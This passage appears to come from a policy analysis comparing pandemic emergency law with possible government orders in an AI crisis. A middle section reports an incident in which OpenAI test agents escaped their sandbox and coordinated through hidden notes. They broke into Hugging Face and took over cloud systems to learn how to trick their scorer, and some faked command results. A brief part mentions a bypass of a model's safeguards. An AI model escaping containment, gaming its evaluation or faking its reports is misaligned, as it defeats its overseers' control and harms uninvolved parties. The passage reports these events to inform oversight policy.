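Passing the law in advance would save far more time, but every later president would then have the power, including one who wanted to punish a company for its politics. Short time limits and written findings would reduce this danger but not remove it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests the danger is realistic.

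Congress could reduce the risk by requiring shutdown controls and reporting systems now, and by funding the agency that has to check them. Such controls and systems take months to build, so a law passed in the middle of a crisis would come too late. With finer controls, Anthropic might not have had to cut off every user in June 2026. Congress could enact the power to give orders at the same time, on the condition that every order expires within weeks unless Congress votes to extend it.

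## Why some measures survived and others fell

Until Congress passes an emergency law for AI, officials who want to act fast will have to predict how judges will read older statutes. The pandemic rulings can look like a poor guide because, on the same day in January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked a vaccine rule that let workers choose weekly tests instead and allowed another that had no testing option.

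### How often governments lost

Most legal challenges to COVID-19 measures failed. Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* summarizes a study by Michelle Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet, who searched state and federal decisions from March 2020 to March 2023. Out of more than 1,000 lawsuits, they found 112 in which a challenger had won on at least one claim. Most of the winners had argued either that an order violated religious liberty or that an agency or official had exceeded the powers a legislature gave them.

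*Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts during the COVID-19* (Mok and Posner, 2022) covers only federal civil liberties cases that did not involve religion. Governments had lost 14.2 percent of them by January 27, 2022. Posner and Mok's earlier article, *During covid, judges’ partisan splits become clear* (2021), combined more than 150 such cases with 38 religious ones collected by Zalman Rothschild. Governments lost about 20 percent of the combined cases, and their loss rate fell from 30.4 percent in the spring of 2020 to 10.8 percent later.

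That decline happened even though the Supreme Court was becoming less willing to defer to officials over the same period. The Court decided very few of these cases, so its change barely affects the totals. Officials had also improvised many of the early orders, which may have made them easier to challenge in court.

These percentages are a poor guide to a large federal measure's risk of losing in court. Most of the lawsuits were about state and local orders, and a simple count gives a ruling on one county's gun range the same weight as the ruling that ended the eviction moratorium nationwide. Challengers won at least one ruling against each of the best-known federal orders: both eviction moratoriums and the vaccine rules for large employers, health workers and contractors.

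Vladeck (2022), in *Emergency Relief During Emergencies*, thinks Mok and Posner greatly undercount the Supreme Court's interventions. They included only four of its rulings, leaving out the religious and election cases and every order without a majority opinion. He also objects that they treated interim orders as judgments on whether a measure was lawful.

### Five explanations

| Possible reason a measure survived or fell | A case that fits | A case that does not |
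|---|---|---|
| How closely it matched the statute and the agency's usual work | Health care worker rule: allowed | CDC's transport mask order: canceled |
| Whether the government paid or commanded | Vaccine purchases: stood | Contractor mandate: blocked |
| Whether anyone harmed could sue | August 2020 unemployment payments: never tested in court | CARES Act eviction moratorium: harmed landlords but ran its full term |
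| Whether it finished its work before a ruling | Federal employee mandate: blocked after nearly all staff had complied | New York's worship limits: blocked after the governor had eased them |
| The judges' political outlook | OSHA rule: stopped by six Republican appointees | Health care worker rule: allowed with two of their votes |

How well a measure fit its statute explains more of the rulings than any other factor. The health department had long set infection rules for hospitals under a law that let it require what it found necessary for patients' safety. The CDC, by contrast, had never regulated leases on a scale close to that of its eviction moratorium.

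The CDC's order requiring masks on planes, trains and buses is harder to explain. It targeted infected people traveling between states, which is about as close to the agency's normal work as a pandemic measure could be. A federal judge in Florida canceled it anyway in April 2022. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (Adler, Parmet, Tvrdy and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the rulings that relied on the major questions doctrine. The statute allows "sanitation", but the judge took the word to mean cleaning things. Later that month, another judge of the same court upheld the order.

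Judges can disagree about how well a measure fits an agency's legal authority, as they did over OSHA's vaccine rule. An official can predict their ruling with some confidence only if the statute is specific or the agency has often done something similar.

Paying for something is legally safer than ordering it when the government asks only for what it is buying. Vaccine makers agreed to deliver vaccine, and no court stopped the purchases. The vaccine mandate for federal contractors was also a term of payment, but it had little to do with what the government was buying, and three appeals courts ruled against it. Some commands survived, including priority-rated orders, and so did the vaccine rule for health care workers. That rule was a condition on hospitals' funding, but it felt like a command to a nurse who did not want the vaccine.

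Some legally doubtful measures never reached a judge. The Army's claim that delivering 100 million vaccine doses was a "prototype" project was at least as bold as the CDC's reading of "other measures". But only a competing vaccine maker would have had much chance of getting a court to hear a challenge, and the main competitors had their own agreements. The president's extra unemployment payments in August 2020 also rested on a stretched reading of the law, but hardly anyone had a reason to object.

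A measure with a weak legal basis may survive because no one sues, but one with a strong legal basis can survive a lawsuit. The CARES Act's eviction moratorium gave landlords a reason to sue because it cost them money, but Congress had written it into law.

A measure can also achieve its purpose before the courts rule on it. Nearly all federal employees had complied with their vaccine mandate or asked for an exemption by the time a judge blocked it. Officials can't rely on this, though. The Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on worship attendance even though the governor had already eased them.

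Vladeck argues that judges should have given several pandemic measures more time. In the OSHA case, the challengers predicted billions of dollars in unrecoverable costs, and the government predicted thousands of lives saved. The majority wrote, "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs." Vladeck finds this stunning, since courts normally weigh harms when deciding whether to suspend a measure during a lawsuit. He thinks if the Court had weighed them properly, it could have left the eviction moratorium in place for months, even while doubting that the moratorium was lawful.

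He is right about the usual test. But when a rule is as short-lived as OSHA's, a court has to give the legal question a lot of weight, because its interim order is effectively the only one.

Judges' politics mattered most in the religious cases. In the federal decisions on bans and limits on religious gatherings that Rothschild (2022) surveyed, no judge appointed by a Democratic president sided with the worshippers, compared with 66 percent of Republican appointees and 82 percent of Trump appointees. Mok and Posner found that judges also split along ideological lines over the federal eviction moratoriums and vaccine mandates. Republican appointees were more sympathetic to claims about guns and property, and Democratic appointees to claims about abortion. In ordinary challenges to business closures, however, the judges' politics made little difference.

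The Supreme Court's Democratic appointees supported both vaccine rules and the moratorium, so the outcomes depended on the Republican appointees. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh treated the two vaccine rules differently, which the wording of the statutes and the agencies' past practice can explain but party can't. Judges' politics probably affects how much they defer to an agency, but the judges in the middle, whose votes decided these cases, still respond to the statute.

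### Title 42: three years in force

The longest-lasting of the disputed orders was the border-expulsion policy known as Title 42, after the part of the U.S. Code that contains the public health laws. From March 2020, CDC orders let border officials expel migrants quickly, usually without a chance to apply for asylum. The CDC relied on its power to suspend the entry of people from a country if there is a serious risk that they will bring in a communicable disease. This power comes from the section next to the one the CDC used for the eviction moratorium.

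The expulsions matched the law behind them more closely than the moratorium did, since that law expressly covers keeping people out. In March 2022 a federal appeals court held that the government could probably expel the families who had sued, though not to places where they would face persecution or torture. The public health benefit of the expulsions was more doubtful, because the virus was already spreading throughout the United States.

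The Biden administration kept the expulsion policy for more than a year, then decided in April 2022 that it was no longer necessary. Gorsuch (2023), in *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, writes that a group of states sued in Louisiana to keep the policy going, arguing that the CDC had to give notice and invite public comment before ending it. He adds that the states did not seriously dispute that the health justification had lapsed, but wanted fewer people crossing the border. The judge agreed and ordered the government to continue the expulsions, which the CDC had started without inviting comment.

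In November a judge in Washington, ruling for asylum seekers, held the orders unlawful and canceled them nationwide. The government was then under one court order to enforce the policy and another that practically forbade enforcing it. In December the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the Washington ruling at the states' request. Gorsuch dissented along with the three Democratic appointees, writing that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis." The policy ended with the public health emergency in May 2023, and the Court dismissed the case as moot a week later.

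The Title 42 expulsions therefore lasted more than three years, far longer than OSHA's rule or either eviction order. For roughly the last year, the agency responsible thought they served no health purpose. The Supreme Court never decided whether they were lawful. Survival is a poor test of whether an emergency measure was good, since OSHA's vaccine rule fell even though it might have saved thousands of lives.

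### Gorsuch and his critics

Justice Gorsuch used the dismissal to attack pandemic powers in general. He wrote that Americans might have lived through "the greatest intrusions on civil liberties in the peacetime history of this country." His examples included closed schools and churches, the eviction moratorium and the vaccine rules. He accepted that decisive executive action is sometimes necessary, but complained that legislatures had too often stayed silent while officials ruled by decree. He also thought the National Emergencies Act might need review, because the number of declared emergencies kept growing.

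Vladeck, in *28. Justice Gorsuch and the COVID Emergency*, calls Gorsuch's historical comparison ridiculous and mentions slavery as one of many worse examples. Gorsuch's account of the pandemic is also one-sided, because in eight pages he does not mention that COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. Fortune (2023) included the death toll when it reported his statement.

Public health lawyers tend to see the opposite danger. *Judicial Trends in the Era of Covid-19*, an article published three months before Gorsuch's statement, concludes that the courts "have placed public health in peril." Parmet makes a similar case in a 2025 interview with The Regulatory Review, *Rising Judicial Skepticism of Public Health Agencies*. She says that judges deferred considerably to health officials for most of American history, but have now largely replaced that deference with skepticism. She also objects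 to the uncertainty that the major questions doctrine creates for agencies facing a new threat.

In the Stanford summary, Mello also criticizes strict readings of emergency laws, but she accepts that judges can reasonably ask for better evidence as an emergency goes on and officials learn more about the disease.

Gorsuch is most convincing on Title 42, where states used a disease order to deal with migration. His critics have the better argument about the first months of an emergency, when a legislature may not yet know what it needs to authorize. As a remedy, Gorsuch wants legislatures to reconsider how much emergency power officials should have, and Parmet wants them to spell out which powers health agencies have and how closely courts should review them. They would probably disagree about how much power to grant, but both want legislators to make that decision explicitly.

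### Four later rulings

The Supreme Court has since decided four other important cases about emergency or expert power.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants let it push the industry from coal toward cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that the agency needed clear authorization from Congress for such a large power, and stressed that it had previously set limits that plants could meet by running more cleanly. This supports the explanation that a measure's survival depended on how closely it matched the agency's usual work.

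In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the education secretary's claim that he could cancel about $430 billion of student loans because of the pandemic under a law that lets him "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency. The case is further evidence that a measure can be struck down even if it gives people money. It also shows that the outcome can depend on finding a plaintiff who is able to sue. Missouri could sue because a state agency would have lost fees for servicing loans, but on the same day the Court threw out a challenge by two borrowers who could not show that the plan had caused their injury.

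In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves, so it matters more that a measure closely matches the statute's words. They must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given an agency, so a phrase like "finds necessary" gives the agency some latitude.

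The Republican appointees outvoted the Democratic appointees in all three cases, which also fits the political explanation, but the tariff case of February 2026 does not fit it. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, claiming that the power to "regulate … importation" let him tax imports in response to drug trafficking and trade deficits. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that this power did not let him impose the tariffs.

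Two Trump appointees, Gorsuch and Barrett, joined Roberts and the three Democratic appointees in the majority. Kavanaugh dissented with Thomas and Alito, as the National Agricultural Law Center notes. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, King, Farah and Clark (2026) report in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. The Democratic appointees thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and a measure that fails under both methods fits its statute very poorly.

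The tariffs also show that a measure can have large effects before a court strikes it down. They had been in force for about a year, and the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different trade law. That law mentions import surcharges by name, but limits them to 15 percent and to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

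## Where a pandemic and an AI crisis differ

Officials who know which pandemic measures survived in court would still have to judge how closely an AI crisis would resemble a pandemic. The best evidence so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models attacked it during a test, although nobody had told them to. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish.

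### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and the other was a research model that only a few of its staff used. It ran them as agents in a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The sandbox had one weak point, an internal store of software packages that the agents could reach. OpenAI later published a technical report, which gives most of these dates:

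| 2026 | What the agents did | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Tried to reach the internet, left notes for one another in the software store, and got online | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the store | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it could continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover on July 5 and blocked the flaws they knew of; testing resumed on July 7 |
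| July 8–10 | Got online through a different flaw and found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | Apparently nobody |
| July 11–13 | Ran code in 41 places on Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose it was |
| July 16–21 | Took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems on July 19 | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16; OpenAI linked it to its own test on July 20 and told the public the next day |

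Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied the agents' logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the store, and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the test's answers. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for the attack in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

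The government knew less than either company. Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI said the article contained inaccuracies but didn't identify them. The FBI could have known that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. Even a very strong emergency law would not have stopped the attack, because until July 20 nobody knew which company to send an order to.

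To prevent the attack, officials would have had to act on the warnings of June 27 or July 5, but OpenAI had no duty to tell them about either. Covino and his colleagues found no federal requirement to report such incidents. California's law gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but only those that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety tests like this one, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In August a state emergency official told a hearing that even the completed attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI, which once fought the law, has since asked California to toughen it (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

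### What the government could have ordered

Once OpenAI came forward, the government knew which company to address but had few useful orders to give it. An export control letter, like the one that made Anthropic suspend two models in June, restricts access by foreign nationals. The research model had no customers, so a letter could at most have stopped OpenAI's foreign employees from using it, while their American colleagues continued to do so. A letter about GPT-5.6 Sol would have affected a public product, but the evidence for sending one was weak. Greenblatt attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to that model, and OpenAI had tested it without the safeguards that apply to customers.

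The Defense Production Act's power to gather information looks more useful. It was in force that July, and OpenAI supplies the Defense Department. A single demand for the logs of a security failure would also have been closer to an industrial survey than the recurring safety reports the Biden administration wanted were.

On July 31, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat requested a briefing rather than compelling one, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's office, 2026).

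Criminal investigators could have sought a search warrant. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, it would probably have been a crime and might have led to an indictment or sanctions. But the main federal hacking law generally punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion.

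Informal pressure was the fastest option. OpenAI was seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Officials could have asked for a great deal in return, and the company would have had little reason to sue.

### What a judge would have wanted to know

If the government had ordered OpenAI on July 21 to stop running the research model, a judge would have asked whether the danger was continuing. OpenAI had begun disabling the test on July 20, and by July 23 its staff had reported that every model in the same research family was shut down. That would have made the order look unnecessary. But on July 29, OpenAI found and shut down a version its staff had missed. Government inspectors might have found it sooner. The AI Kill Switch Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives,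 would require the government to verify a shutdown through audits, inspections or other checks. It would also require the developer to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

The judge would also have asked how much harm the agents had done and whether a narrower order, such as cutting the tests off from the internet, would have been enough. The agents took credentials and private data, but nobody reported an injury. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. The outside investigators did not check this claim, which mattered a great deal for any order covering GPT-5.6 Sol.

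OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the intrusion and the planned repairs. The investigators also couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticized these limits, and one objected that OpenAI could remove material from the published findings.

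More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that the investigators saw were obviously trials, and they found no sign that agents had altered the master record. But they had little time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the logs. In one case, the model failed to point out that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description.

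None of this makes the findings wrong. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI let them return twice for more data. But a judge who wanted to know whether the danger had passed would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, asking a court to order changes to its practices. He complained that nobody can tell how great the future danger is, and blamed OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In an ordinary lawsuit, the state can demand documents and get the missing information over time, but an official defending an emergency order in its first week can't wait that long.

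### Evidence and cooperation

When OSHA defended its vaccine rule, it could cite deaths that health authorities had counted. The justices accepted that the virus killed people but disagreed about the agency's power. An AI developer could dispute the danger itself, using test results that only its own staff had seen. Such a dispute is probably the greatest obstacle to acting fast, and a broader statute would remove it only if it also gave officials access to the evidence.

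Officials can also get basic facts wrong. When a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI over the attack, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office published an announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, that described an experimental model the company had "released". It was a research model that OpenAI never released. The mistake does little harm in a press release, but an emergency order based on it would be easy to challenge in court.

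In an AI crisis, the company that caused the danger may also be the only one that can end it quickly. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. No federal agency knew those systems well enough to do the same. The government would therefore need help from a developer's engineers on the same day that the developer's lawyers were fighting the government's order. Vaccine makers had not created the virus, and they had a commercial reason to help during the pandemic.

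A developer can switch off its own AI model, an option no company had with the virus. This makes action easier in an AI crisis if the developer cooperates, and agreements signed beforehand would make cooperation more likely.

### Stopping one company, supplying many

Most of the pandemic's successful measures increased the supply of goods such as masks and vaccines, whereas an AI order would usually aim mainly to stop an activity. Stopping is physically faster, since a developer can end a test within hours, while a vaccine factory takes months to build. It is also legally harder, because a developer may not agree to stop, whereas vaccine makers agreed to sell.

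An AI crisis would still create shortages that money could relieve. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in with American AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model. Covino and his colleagues propose giving agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to the most capable models for defense. The government could buy that access in advance with little risk of a lawsuit.

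An order to frontier AI developers would be much easier to deliver and check because there are so few of them. The eviction moratorium depended on millions of tenants and landlords understanding a form, and OSHA had to use a crude threshold of 100 employees for its vaccine rule. A government could contact every leading American AI developer in one morning and give each a different instruction. But a judge weighing the economic effect of an order would also consider the developer's customers, and a single popular model may have more customers than the number of workers the vaccine rule covered.

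### Thirteen hours, and no obvious end

The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Even the June letter to Anthropic would have come too late if officials had started drafting it when such an attack began. When a danger develops this quickly, automatic alarms and a company's own duty to stop would do more than a federal order.

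The end of an AI emergency would also be harder to recognize. The CDC's second eviction order stopped applying to a county after two weeks of lower transmission, but AI has no comparable measure for officials to track. A short order could end once engineers repair a particular flaw, but the next model may find a different one. In July, the agents found a different flaw two days after OpenAI had reported the first to the software's maker.

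### Laws, copies and foreign developers

The CDC and OSHA stretched old laws, but they at least had laws about disease and workplace hazards, and staff who had worked on both for decades. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that AI expertise is mostly in private hands. Rep. Lieu's office, in a statement supporting the AI Kill Switch Act, said that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. A government without experts or a statute would probably act later and more crudely.

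Government orders to restrict an AI model work only while someone controls the copies. OpenAI could move the research model into restricted storage because it had not shared the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, stopping the developer achieves little, and the government has to protect the model's likely targets instead. This is more like vaccination than quarantine, and it depends more on spending than on orders.

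Foreign developers create a similar problem. A vaccinated American was safer whatever other governments did, but restricting an American model gives no protection against an equally capable foreign one. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports a tech industry argument that controls would only hamper American firms, because Chinese models are free and increasingly powerful. Controls would still have helped in July, when the danger came from an American company's unreleased model. Stopping that model would have protected Hugging Face regardless of what Chinese developers had published. The industry's argument is much stronger against a long ban on an ability that foreign models already have.

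### The case for preparing early

Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written a lot about preventing a loss of control over AI but very little about what to do after one happens. He proposes planning both a response, to contain and neutralize the system, and resilience, by preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage. The Future Society, a nonprofit, similarly points out that although California, New York and the European Union now require reports of AI incidents, there is no federal plan for responding to a system that crosses a dangerous threshold.

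Egan and her colleagues recommend a stronger and better-funded federal center for AI testing, contingency plans for particular scenarios, and regular exercises with companies. They would start with voluntary information sharing, but have officials prepare a plan to make it mandatory if that failed. The Hugging Face incident supports preparing such a plan. OpenAI disclosed a great deal, but only after its victim had gone public, and OpenAI itself set the limits of the outside inquiry.

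The pandemic response suggests that agencies need enough staff to use their legal powers. In March 2020, FEMA could use the Defense Production Act, but its office for the act had only four full-time employees. Agencies overseeing AI would need people who could read a developer's logs, as well as lawyers who could draft an order.

Exercises are an inexpensive way to find such gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on American exercises about AI and engineered viruses, and suggests monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better early warning of outbreaks, and prepared playbooks. Exercises can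 reveal that nobody in the room has the authority to act, but they provide little evidence about which crisis is likely, because the organizers choose the scenario.

Triggers are the hardest thing to prepare. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of "loss of control", although the term already appears in laws and company policies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe as at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. California's law similarly defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of warning officials needed, but it fell far below both thresholds.

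A lower threshold for reports than for orders would solve much of this. Reporting a near miss is a small burden for a developer, so the law could require it even when nobody is hurt. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A government that had received the June 27 alert might still have misjudged it, as OpenAI's own responders did, but it would have had two weeks to ask questions before the attack.

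### The case against treating AI as an emergency

The basic fear is that government will overreach. Vice President Vance warned in 2025, in a speech that Egan and her colleagues quote, that excessive restriction "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. Justice Gorsuch's complaint that officials ruled by decree during the pandemic while legislatures stayed silent would apply to AI too. This fear is more serious for AI than it was for COVID-19 because the evidence is weaker. If only the developer and a few officials have seen the test results, the public can't tell a justified order from a panicked one. But overreach is also easier to avoid with AI, because there are few targets and an order can name one model and one use.

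Favoritism is a greater danger when a measure targets only a few companies. The eviction moratorium treated competing landlords alike, but an order against one AI developer sends customers to its rivals. The judge in California found that the Pentagon had already used a security label to punish Anthropic for its criticism. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar breakouts within days, though neither is known to have caused an attack on this scale. Private bargaining over a model's release could also favor one company, and less visibly. Published criteria that apply to every developer would help, although officials would still decide whose model to test first.

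Temporary controls could also become permanent. The government extended much of the COVID-19 liability shield to the end of 2029, long after the public health emergency had ended, and a court kept the Title 42 expulsions going after the CDC had decided they were unnecessary. AI models will probably keep becoming more capable, so an official who wanted to renew an order could always point to a new danger. Preparation alone doesn't remove this risk, and officials in a standing office with emergency powers might look for reasons to use them.

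California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a different concern when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. That would be a good objection to a law that ignored small models completely, but it would not have been a reason to ignore the research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

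Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the story that an AI agent acted on its own. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it draws some criticism away from the company, because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". His objection also applies to comparisons with a pandemic, which can make a company's choices look like a natural disaster. If the cause was poor security at one company, ordinary lawsuits and safety rules might be a better remedy than emergency powers, and they are certainly better for assigning blame. But California sued almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, so a lawsuit can't replace an emergency order while a model is still attacking someone.

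## The pandemic pattern applied to AI orders

Months before California sued OpenAI, the federal government had tried two faster ways to control frontier models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let officials test their models before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. No court seems to have ruled on either action, so the pandemic cases are the best guide to how judges might have treated them.

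### From the letter to restored access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| 2026 | Event |
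|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 23 | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| June 26 | The department lets a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

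More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government trusted its users.

### Two versions of the danger

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, as Rozenshtein recounts.

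Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the letter arrived, described the method as much more ordinary, saying it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company's June 30 account added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried on the exploit wrote the same demonstration. There were at least eight of these, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, the order removed little danger, because an attacker could have switched to another model.

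Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion, and it tested only what Amazon had reported. Officials might reasonably have feared that the same trick would work on more dangerous requests. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" even before the company improved them. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

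The fix was a new filter. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### Two grounds in export law

The Commerce Department based the letter on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither is the weapons-related power that Just Security had suspected.

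Both grounds match the government's stated worry fairly well. A model that is unusually good at hacking is plausibly an emerging technology, and foreign spies would want it. But the department can control only exports and similar transfers. Anthropic's customers used the models over the internet, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

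The order was also much broader than the concern about spies. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a temporary control listing the technical features that worry it, so every developer would know the limit.

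### The customer that sued

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could not win back ground lost to competitors during the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

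Legion could probably have shown a concrete injury, since the order cut off its own staff. Winning would have been harder, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency. A challenger therefore generally has to show that the department clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyers at Spencer Fane discussed the dismissal in the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), which argues that companies still need clear guidelines.

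### What a judge would probably have asked

A judge would have wanted to see the evidence. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. The CDC and OSHA, by contrast, published long explanations of their pandemic rules. The Commerce Department could have shown a judge classified material in private, but only if it had that material ready. In the separate dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and ruled for Anthropic, while the appeals court in Washington, where Legion had sued, deferred to the Pentagon.

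The judge might also have asked why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's report was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic already limited it to selected partners. The government could have answered that the less protected version needed at least as much control, but that was not the reason that prompted the letter.

A narrower order was possible, because the department wrote one two weeks later. The June 26 letter exempted the trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees. The original letter had barred those employees, and Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

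The administration's motive would also have come up. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which makes it less likely that the order's only aim was to punish Anthropic.

Like most of the pandemic measures, the order would probably have stayed in force for its first two weeks, but a year-long ban would have been at serious risk of being struck down. The department would have had to defend its new reading of "export" despite its own earlier advice and a House bill that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

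### The voluntary review

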